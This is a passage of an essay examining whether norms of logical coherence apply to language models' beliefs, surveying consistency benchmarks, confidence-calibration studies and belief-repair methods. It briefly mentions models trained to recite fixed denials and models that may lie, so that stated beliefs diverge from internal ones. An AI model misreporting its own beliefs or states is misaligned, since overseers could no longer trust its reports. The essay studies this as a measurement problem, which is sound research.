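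Easwaran acknowledges worries about giving every belief the same value and adding up the results. But if we scored only the whole story, a historian who made one mistake would do no better than one who made a thousand.

Smith, in *Risky Belief*, also defends closure, accepting that it can justify belief in improbable conjunctions. Clermont avoids this result by calculating degrees of belief differently. When uncertainty comes from poor or missing evidence, he measures how far the evidence proves a statement. A degree of belief of 0.4 that Dave committed a crime then doesn't imply 0.6 that he didn't, because some belief may remain uncommitted. On his account, a conjunction is as well proved as its least proved part, so it passes the threshold if every part does.

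Clermont's rule might suit a court that wants to know how far the evidence has proved a case, but it is a poor guide to how often every statement in a list will be right. If sixty answers each have a probability of 0.95, the rule gives their conjunction 0.95 too, although the expected number of wrong answers is three. Clermont treats an author's admission of error as a statement of probability, separate from the author's beliefs. A developer deciding whether to rely on the whole list needs the probability that it contains an error.

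Leitgeb argues that giving up closure causes trouble when people learn things. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of two independent answers, and its threshold for belief is 0.85. It believes both answers but not their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.81. It then learns that the first answer is right. The probability of the conjunction rises to 0.9, so the model comes to believe it. Leitgeb thinks that learning something one already believes shouldn't change one's beliefs in this way.

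Kyburg's distinction between practical certainty and evidence suggests a reply. The model's belief in the first answer came with a doubt of 0.1, and learning that the answer is right removed that doubt, so it isn't surprising that a further belief becomes reasonable. The drawback of this reply is that a list of someone's outright beliefs is no longer enough to predict how new information will change those beliefs.

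Part of the disagreement may come from the word "belief". Littlejohn (2024) emphasises in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle* that whether beliefs must be consistent depends on which attitude the word refers to. Kaplan conceded in 2013 that his definition captures only one sense of the word.

Dellsén uses this by applying closure to *acceptance* rather than belief. To accept a statement is to treat it as given for some purpose. A defence lawyer accepts in court that her client is innocent, whatever she believes. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward a thesis together in a paper which noted that they were "listed in the order of degree of belief in the central thesis".

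Dellsén argues that closure and consistency apply to whatever a person accepts in order to explain something. Inconsistent premises can't all be true, so they can't make up a correct explanation. A physicist who explains Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, must also be free to combine the atomic theory of matter with the kinetic theory of heat. Dellsén's view preserves the most convincing part of Kaplan's argument. A historian can treat all the claims in her book as given while she explains why Europeans emigrated to North America, and still believe that the book contains a mistake. That belief doesn't help explain emigration, so she has no reason to include it among her premises.

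## Whether norms of coherence apply to a language model

Kyburg, Kaplan and Christensen disagree about what logic requires of a believer, but they all write about people, who certainly have beliefs. It is less obvious that a language model has them. A toy fortune-telling ball that answers "yes" and then "no" to the same question isn't mistaken about anything, because it has no beliefs. An evaluator needs some reason to think that a model differs from the ball in this respect before treating a conflict between its answers as a fault of belief.

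Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is *arational* because the standard doesn't apply to it. They argue that the standard applies to some language models and not to others, depending on their training.

### Training for text and training for truth

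Their argument starts from the premise that truth is the standard for belief but not for imagination. If someone believes they are head chef at a French restaurant and they aren't, their belief is defective, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen. They would have done nothing wrong by only imagining it.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and its internal states are good if they help it do that. The model may build up an accurate picture of the world because accuracy helps it predict, but nothing would be wrong with a simpler, false picture that predicted the text just as well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs. It also need not be consistent, because people contradict one another online and a good model of their text has to reflect that.

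Later training can turn a model's internal states into beliefs. If people rate the model's answers and reward the truthful ones, truth becomes part of what those states are for. Training on text selected for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect. One difficulty is that raters can only reward answers they think are true.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that we can't infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans track the truth because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A model trained only on prediction might likewise track the truth because it helps with prediction. Hofweber's side can reply that even if tracking the truth is useful for prediction, that doesn't make truth the standard by which the model's states succeed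 or fail.

This dispute matters little for most answers from chat models, since developers train these models to be truthful, but it matters more where developers reward something else. Suppose a company trains a model to recite a fixed denial when asked about its preferences. The model then gives the denial because of company policy, whether or not it is true, so a conflict between the denial and the model's other answers may not mean that its beliefs are incoherent.

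Even when the norm applies, it can be hard to tell whether a model has broken it. A chat model learns from contradictory text and is then trained for truthfulness, so an inconsistency could mean that it failed to become truthful or that it accurately learned the contradictions in the text. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these explanations by controlling how consistent the training text is.

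Training a language model on consistent texts may not be enough to make its degrees of belief coherent. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), trained small models from scratch on consistent texts in an artificial language that could only express the order of 200 objects. The models' degrees of belief were still inconsistent overall, but they became more coherent when the models trained further on texts they had generated.

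A possible reason, which they take from voting theory, is that texts can each be consistent but disagree with one another. Suppose a third of the texts rank three objects in the order A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of the texts put A before B, two-thirds put B before C, and two-thirds put C before A. A model that follows the majority on each question ends up with three beliefs that can't all be true. Credences of 2/3 in each would be coherent, since the three doubts of 1/3 add up to 1. The conflict arises only when the model turns these credences into outright beliefs, as in a lottery with three tickets.

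### From truth to consistency

Hofweber and colleagues argue that inconsistent beliefs conflict with the aim of truth, so a model with this aim ought to be consistent. The argument holds for their example of believing both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. One of those beliefs must be false, and no evidence could make both more likely than not. But the preface case casts doubt on the general claim.

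If the errors in the model's sixty answers are independent, its remark that at least one answer is wrong is very probably true. Keeping the remark therefore serves the aim of believing truths, even though it makes the set inconsistent. Dropping it would do little to serve the aim of avoiding falsehoods, because the sixty answers probably contain a falsehood either way.

The model would gain only a small chance of being right about everything by dropping the remark. Someone who values that chance, as Lehrer did, can still accept the step from truth to consistency.

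Hofweber and colleagues have a better argument for a different norm. They apply Joyce's result about accuracy to models trained for truthfulness and conclude that their credences should obey the probability axioms. A model can obey those axioms while giving all sixty answers and remarking that at least one is wrong. The argument can even be a reason not to make the model consistent. Suppose further training lowered its credence in "at least one answer is wrong" from 0.954 to 0.05, so that it could believe that all sixty answers were right. If the errors are independent, the expected squared-distance penalty for that statement would rise from about 0.04 to 0.86.

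### Reading a credence from the next word

The probability axioms can only be applied to a model if it has credences and someone can measure them. A model assigns probabilities to words, whereas credences concern propositions. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

credence in p = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

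Suppose the model is asked whether it can translate Finnish. It assigns a probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other ways of agreeing, such as "sure", 0.20 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. The model's credence is the probability of agreement divided by the total probability of replies that answer the question, which is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Without the division it would be 0.60, because the probability of evasive replies would be treated as doubt.

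The formula deliberately doesn't force the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1, because otherwise the measure couldn't detect a model whose credences don't. Li et al. used almost the same measure when they found that Qwen3.8-27B often rejected both a statement and its negation.

The formula leaves out hedged replies, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think this is a mistake. "Probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes to a proposition just as "yes" and "no" do. But it is unclear how to combine, say, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. If the hedges are ignored and a model gives 0.90 to "unlikely", 0.04 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no", the formula gives the absurd result of a 0.8 credence. The probabilities also change when someone rewords the question.

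The measure has another limit, which Hofweber and colleagues point out. It captures only *revealed* belief, so it doesn't work for a model that can lie. If a model has learned to deny that it would ever mislead a user, the measure will assign it a low credence in "I would mislead a user" whatever it believes.

Keeling and Street also criticise the alternatives. If an evaluator asks the model for a number, the reply is a random draw from the numbers it might have given. If the evaluator asks a yes-or-no question many times and counts the answers, the result depends on the *temperature*, which controls how random the output is. A model that says "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 would say it 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% of the time at 2. Using the training temperature, usually 1, avoids this distortion, but Keeling and Street argue that nobody has explained why the frequency of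 an answer should match a credence. They think it plausible that models have credences, but warn that the credences researchers attribute to them may generally be wrong.

The randomness is a less serious objection than the missing explanation, because an evaluator can average over many replies. Without an explanation, an incoherent set of numbers might show only that the measure is poor.

### Four standards for a belief

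Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and estimates whether the model represents the sentence as true. For such a representation to count as a belief, it should meet four standards, each of which is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects the model should know about.
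- **Coherence:** it respects logic or the probability axioms, covers combinations such as "A and B", and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write, so tampering with it should make the model's answers worse.

Coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs because other properties have it too. One of their examples is truth in some other possible world. A representation of what is true in the world of a detailed, consistent novel would pass every test of logic, but it wouldn't be a belief about our world. Another is being believed by most Westerners. That property could pass a test on statements and their negations, but a test on conjunctions might expose it, since most people can believe A and most can believe B while only a minority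 believe both.

Accuracy alone is also too weak. In earlier work, probes that had scored over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% accuracy when the tests included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

On this account, coherence helps determine whether a model has beliefs at all, whereas for Hofweber's group it is a standard that existing beliefs can fail to meet. The two ideas are compatible if a believer can have some conflicting beliefs but not too many. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, while models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often do. It suggests that many of the fine-tuned models are simply broken. A model whose answer to a question varies at random may have no belief for the evaluator to criticise.

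*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests something close to the "use" standard without looking inside the model. The researchers gave models cases about patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case, they asked for three probability judgements and thirteen decisions, such as whether to test the patient. If a model has a degree of belief about the patient, a single hidden number should predict all sixteen responses.

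For highly capable models, it largely did. Predictions based on that number put responses in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses. The researchers accept that a sceptic can still deny that the hidden number is a belief. But the result answers part of Keeling and Street's objection, since it shows that a capable model's stated probability helps predict what else the model will do.

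### What "well supported" can mean

Kyburg defends inconsistent beliefs only when they are well supported. For a model, being well supported could mean that its stated confidence is well calibrated, which an evaluator can check without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

Some models' stated confidence is nearly useless by this standard. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Such a model can't use Kyburg's defence, because near-certainty about each of sixty answers leaves too little doubt for it to expect a mistake among them. The right repair may be to lower its stated confidence and keep all the answers.

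Support could instead mean the probability that the model assigns internally to its answer, which often differs from the confidence it reports. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models. Across individual classification questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Instruction-tuned models tended to report higher confidence than untuned models, and their reports were further from their actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.29 compared with 0.19.

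It isn't settled which measure better predicts correctness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons disagree, and that which measure does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence is a better guide to whether a model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, and later chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, numerical ratings were higher for the right one 51% to 68% of the time, compared with 62% to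 80% for internal probabilities. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting whether the model would show its answer.

That could happen if the ratings were noisy estimates of correctness and the models withheld answers with low ratings. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from internal probabilities. What remained still predicted the later decision but barely predicted correctness. A report of 95% confidence may therefore indicate that the model will stick to its answer, and the missing 5% may not be a probability of error. In that case, adding up the missing percentages across answers would not reliably estimate how many are wrong.

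The meaning closest to Kyburg's is support from the evidence the model has, such as a patient's record, a search result or a calculation it has just done. Hofweber and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the idea of evidence was clear for language models. It seems clear enough when a patient's test results are in the prompt, but models don't always weigh such evidence correctly. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that the probabilities models gave after new evidence differed on average by up to 30% from the correct update of their earlier ones.

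A model's own reasoning also becomes part of the basis for its answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, two models reasoned about the same case several times and gave a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. Coherence norms apply to what one believer holds at one time, and it is debatable whether answers to sixty questions asked in sixty separate conversations meet that description.

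### Whether actions fit stated beliefs

There is good evidence that models have some internal confidence that guides what they do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence and internal word probabilities each capture only part of a richer internal state. These findings strengthen the case that models have something like credences, but they also support Keeling and Street's warning about measuring them.

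*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model acts on. Models estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the estimate reflected all the relevant information, also knowing the model's decision wouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient had the condition. The decision added information in all sixteen combinations of model and medical task, though the effect was usually small for the strongest models. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, adding the decision reduced prediction error by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

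The models that did well on this test didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a model acts on its stated beliefs just by checking whether they are coherent.

Pal and colleagues found that models in a betting market often bet against the outcome they considered more likely, even when the models were accurate and well calibrated. By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that the strongest model it examined in detail made similar choices whether the researchers described a decision as a bet, a probability cutoff or a trade-off between two kinds of error.

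Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the studies also use different standards. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* mainly tests whether one underlying number predicts a model's responses, allowing a different cutoff for each type of decision. A model that calls an event 60% likely but refuses a 2:1 bet on it can pass that test if it is equally cautious about similar bets. Its belief may be stable even if the stated 60% poorly predicts which bets it will accept.

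## What existing consistency checks demand

Most published consistency checks don't depend on whether a model has beliefs. They compare its answers and count the combinations that break some rule, and the choice of rule often settles Kyburg's question without discussion. Checks on yes-or-no verdicts tend to require a model to affirm "A and B" whenever it affirms A and B separately. Checks on probabilities require only that the probability given for "A and B" be consistent with those given for A and B.

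### Rules for yes-or-no verdicts

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, state the stricter rule exactly:

verdict on "p and q" = (verdict on p) and (verdict on q)

Under this equation, a model that affirms the conjunction must affirm both parts, and a model that affirms both parts must affirm the conjunction. Kyburg accepts the first requirement but rejects the second.

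A model with coherent credences can fail the second demand with only two statements. Suppose it answers "yes" whenever its credence is above one half. It gives 0.7 to a parcel arriving on Monday and 0.7 to an unrelated payment clearing that day, so the probability of both is 0.49. It should therefore answer yes to each statement and no to their conjunction, which the check counts as inconsistent. Kyburg needed a large lottery because he assumed a high threshold for belief, but the threshold for answering yes to a plain yes-or-no question may be as low as one half.

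The rule is more reasonable for the questions that Ghosh and colleagues had in mind. If a model can look up two facts in a reliable database, it should have almost no doubt about either, and therefore almost none about their conjunction. But a model that knew nothing could also satisfy the rule by answering "no" to every question. Ghosh and colleagues show that accuracy and consistency do not always go together.

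The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar rule for negation, which requires that exactly one of p and not-p hold. Meta's Llama 2 70B broke it by answering "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". The two answers contradict each other, and giving up closure does not excuse them. However, a model that says "no" to both questions also breaks the rule, even though its answers may only mean that it has no opinion.

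A third kind of check uses a conditional. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests whether a model that affirms A and "if A then B" also affirms B. It counts only the cases in which the model affirms both premises, since the others can't show whether it draws the conclusion. No question contains the word "and", but the check still presupposes closure, because B follows only from the two premises together. If a model gives 0.7 to each premise, its credence in B can coherently be as low as 0.4.

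### Repairing a set of beliefs

Some researchers have gone further and changed a model's answers to make them consistent. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a question-answering model's answers in a memory and used a separate program to correct them. The paper used 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, and 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" and "if X is a dog, then X is not a bird".

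Their consistency score measures how often the system believes a rule's conclusion when it believes the rule's condition. Each rule has a single condition, so the score doesn't presuppose closure under conjunction. The repair is more demanding. It uses a *weighted MaxSAT solver*, a program that labels every statement true or false so as to minimize the total weight of the rules it breaks and the model's original answers it changes. Each rule has a weight, and each answer has a weight based on the model's confidence in it.

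For example, the model had labeled both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate" as true. Changing the first label to false would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver changed the second. Over the whole set, the repair raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and accuracy, measured by F1, from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of true statements that the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

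The repair could also make a correct answer wrong. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also believed that rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules treated such facts as weak signs of being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed the original answer, and the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat".

A lottery would cause the same problem in a simpler form. Kassner and colleagues include some rules that list alternatives, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or ...". A lottery version would be "if the lottery has a winner, then ticket 1 wins or ticket 2 wins or ...". Suppose this rule has a weight of 1, and the system denies that ticket 1 will win, that ticket 2 will win, and so on for a million tickets, with a weight of 0.999999 for each denial. Reversing one denial would resolve the conflict with the lowest total penalty. The system would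 then believe that some arbitrary ticket will win, which is almost certainly false. It can't withhold belief instead, because the solver has to label every statement true or false.

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* also describes ConCoRD, a later system that doesn't need handwritten rules. ConCoRD generates several candidate answers to each question, then uses a second model to compare candidates two at a time and judge whether one entails or contradicts the other.

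Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use training to correct inconsistencies. A model starts from a statement, such as "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and generates other statements that follow from it or contradict it. It then estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method chooses the most probable combination of true and false labels that is consistent with those relations, and trains the model on the result.

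Akyürek and colleagues call deductive closure necessary for a model to be truthful, and define it by two properties. If a model gives high probability to both P and Q, the two must be compatible, and if it gives high probability to P and P implies Q, it must also give high probability to Q. These properties are weaker than closure under conjunction. Kyburg's ticket-holder has both, since any two of the lottery beliefs are compatible and anything that follows from one of them is at least as probable as that belief. Every coherent set of credences has both properties, as long as "high" means above a fixed threshold of at least one half.

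*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes the most explicit demand for joint consistency. It covers systems that collect claims from many documents, for instance to write an incident report. Checking the claims in pairs isn't enough. Suppose there are only two offices, and three documents claim that Ana and Ben have different offices, that Ben and Carl do, and that Ana and Carl do. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. The paper proves that larger sets can also conflict only when every claim is included.

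The method uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims is consistent. If the group is inconsistent, the method narrows it to what Pollock called a minimal inconsistent set, a conflict that would disappear if any one claim were removed. To keep as many claims as possible, it then deletes only a small number, including at least one from each conflict found so far. It repeats these steps until the model finds no more conflicts.

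This suits the conflicts they describe, such as two documents that give different dates for the same event, but not the model with sixty answers and a closing remark that at least one is wrong. Deleting any one statement would make the rest consistent, and because the method counts claims without weighing their probability, it provides no basis for choosing which to delete. If it deleted the seventh answer, the remaining statements would imply that the seventh answer was wrong, although the model was 95% sure that answer was right.

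### Ten rules for forecasts

Checks on probabilities avoid these problems because they never convert a credence into a yes-or-no answer. Paleka and colleagues published the most systematic set in December 2024, with ten rules for forecasts of future events. The table gives each rule, how often OpenAI's o1-mini broke it on questions from prediction markets, and how closely violations of the rule correlated with forecasting error across the models tested. All the correlations on these questions were positive, on a scale where 0 means the two were unrelated and 1 means they rose together perfectly.

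| Rule | What it requires of the forecasts | Broken by o1-mini | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same number | 56% | 0.57 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as probable | 27% | 0.51 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 0.20 |
| And | "A and B" lies between the floor and the ceiling | 24% | 0.68 |
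| Or | "A or B" lies between its own two limits | 48% | 0.14 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | 0.20 |
| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 |
| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 30% | 0.78 |
| Expected evidence | A equals its average over B and not-B | 47% | 0.20 |

The "and" rule requires only that the probability of a conjunction fall within the lower and upper bounds that follow from the probability axioms. A forecaster can follow this rule and still give A and B each enough probability for belief while giving their conjunction too little.

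Forecasts are never perfectly consistent, so Paleka and colleagues measure how inconsistent they are. Their *arbitrage metric* is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts if they were prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log q − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 0.5 probability of winning an election and a 0.6 probability of not winning. The trader moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns about 0.01 whatever the result.

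They use that profit of 0.01 as the cut-off for failing a check. The metric is stricter for forecasts near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.057.

The "and" rule was among the more informative. Violations of it correlated with forecasting error at 0.54 to 0.72 across two question sets and two ways of measuring violations, whereas the correlations for the negation rule ranged from −0.36 to 0.67. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

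Some of the rules are also easy to satisfy without forecasting anything. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten, including the "and" rule. It would fail only the "but" rule and the two conditional rules.

### When forcing consistency helps

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaced its forecasts with the trader's corrected prices. They corrected for negation, paraphrase or expected evidence, in some cases repeating the correction up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate.

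Kassner and colleagues had found a large gain in accuracy from a similar idea. The difference probably comes from what the corrections were based on. BeliefBank's rules contained true information about the world, such as that nothing is both a dog and a bird. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Rules like the one about dogs and birds are well suited to removing the false ones. The arbitrage program had only the model's own forecasts to work with, and when two forecasts conflict, logic alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

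The training method of Akyürek and colleagues also relied on the model's own judgements, but it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on a fact-checking test from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that enforces consistency, accuracy was 77.5%, so about half of the gain came from training on the extra statements. The rest may have arisen because language models are often better at identifying what follows from a statement than at judging whether it is true. If so, comparing a claim with its consequences can bring out knowledge that the model did not use when asked directly.

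### Persistent incoherence and rewording noise

The models in those experiments are now old. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models' probabilities obey the *law of total probability*. Under this law, the probability of an event equals the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how probable each case is.

In one of the problems, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their past reports which sources are careful and which are careless. It answers five questions in separate conversations: how likely the plant is to close, how likely one newspaper is to be careful, how likely that newspaper is to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each of those two cases. The correct answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.742, 0.114 and 0.374. They are consistent because 0.258 × 0.114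 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure calculated from its other answers. The gap, called the *residual*, is measured in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average residuals, at 0.08 and 0.12, or less than 2 percentage points. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, at 0.37.

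A residual can arise because a model's judgements conflict or because its answers shift whenever the wording does. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If a model's judgements fit together and only the wording disturbs them, its residuals should scatter around zero. If its judgements conflict, they should stay away from zero in every wording. Averaging over three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so the estimate subtracts it:

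(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual over three wordings)² − (rewording noise)² ÷ 3

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 both had an average residual of 0.26 and about the same amount of rewording noise. But Gemini's persistent residual was 0.28, while GLM's was 0.11 and could have been zero. Asking each model the same question several times and averaging the answers should therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's.

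Potash detected persistent incoherence in four of the seven models: Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek V4-Pro and, to a small degree, GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of it varied from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove it. The estimates rest on only 83 cases per model and have wide uncertainty ranges.

Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual is still useful as a warning, because an evaluator can calculate it without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When residuals were large, the calculated figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and only 28% of the time for Haiku.

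Li and colleagues also separated incoherence from noise when they tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.122 for the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote out. Jev's answers vary slightly when the same request is repeated, but its violations were about five times as large as that variation could explain.

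When exactly one of three labels had to be correct, Jev's probabilities for the three added up to 1.14 on average. The lottery example doesn't justify this, because a ticket-holder's credences that each of the million tickets will win add up to exactly 1.

*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps the same belief as a conversation continues. It uses multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so a model's ability to find the right answer can't affect the result. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased logical failures.

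### Conjunctions rated above their parts

How often models commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on the model and the question. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave five models 50 problems in which a conjunction must not be more probable than one of its parts. The models broke this rule in 0% to 10% of cases. When evidence for an outcome grew stronger step by step, their probabilities should have moved steadily in one direction, but 27% to 47% of cases contained a reversal.

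Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two numbers should add up to 100, but the average total ranged from about 92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 117 for GLM-4.7-flash. When the problem stated the probability, the models repeated it correctly and the discrepancy disappeared. So the models could consistently report a probability they were given, but had trouble when they had to estimate one themselves.

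Jev did much worse. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the model a well-known problem of the same kind as Linda the bank teller, and it chose the correct answer in all 500 responses. When they changed the details but kept the structure, it chose the wrong answer in all 500 responses, with an average confidence of about 95%. In a further 15,000 responses to 30 conjunction problems, it broke the rule 54% of the time.

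The perfect score on the original may be due more to the problem's fame than to any grasp of the rule. The contrast with OptimismBench may also have arisen because Jev had to choose the more probable of two statements, which may encourage judging by resemblance, whereas the models in OptimismBench gave numerical probabilities.

A model's answers can also depend on whether it sees the related questions together. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described people such as Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked models how likely it was that he drove a lorry for a living, and how likely it was that he both drove a lorry and belonged to a birdwatching club. In four recent model configurations, the conjunction's probability relative to its less likely part was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the questions came in separate conversations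 than when they came together.

That is a difference in averages, not a rate of violations, and it was smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. But it suggests that a model may look more coherent when it can see the numbers its next answer has to fit. Jhang also cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%.

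### Where Kyburg's argument applies

One way to sort these checks is by whether someone who has coherent credences and affirms whatever is probable enough could fail them. If such a person could fail a check, failing it isn't by itself evidence of a fault.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Could a coherent person fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, conjunction | Affirming A and B separately but not "A and B" | Yes |
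| *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* | Affirming A and "if A then B" but not B | Yes |
| Kassner and colleagues, repair | Any set of labels that breaks the rules | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Any set of claims that can't all be true | Yes |
| Kassner and colleagues, score | Affirming A but not what A alone implies | No, if the rule has no exceptions |
| Paleka and colleagues | Forecasts that break the probability axioms | No |
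| Potash; Li and colleagues | Probabilities that don't add up as they must | No |
| Cho and Koshiyama; Imperatrice and colleagues, conjunction | Rating "A and B" above A or above B | No |

Kyburg's argument challenges the step from accepting each of several claims to accepting all of them together. It therefore leaves intact nearly all the probability checks, including every measured case of the conjunction fallacy, and the half of Ghosh and colleagues' rule that forbids affirming "A and B" while denying A.

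Kyburg's argument doesn't excuse every failure to affirm a conjunction. If a model affirms whatever has a credence above t, and its credences in A and in B are both above (1 + t)/2, then its credence in "A and B" must also be above t. With a threshold of one half, a model that gives more than 0.75 to each part can't coherently deny the conjunction. With a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 0.95. A model that gives 0.7 to a parcel arriving on Monday and 0.7 to a payment arriving that day is below the 0.75 limit, so with a threshold of one half it can coherently deny that both will arrive. But if the record contains only "yes", "yes" and "no", a reader can't distinguish that model from one that was 99% sure of each.

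## Reports a model gives about itself

Kyburg defends an inconsistent set of beliefs only if each belief is well supported. The rules of the lottery guarantee that support by fixing the chance that each ticket will lose. The model's sixty answers about itself have no comparable guarantee. "I can translate Finnish" might rest on test results the model saw in training, on a general picture of what AI assistants can do, or on some access to its own workings. Any of these could be enough for Kyburg, who requires only that a statement be probable given the evidence. A developer who wants to use his defence therefore has to find out how often such answers are right and whether errors tend to occur together.

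### How reliable a single report is

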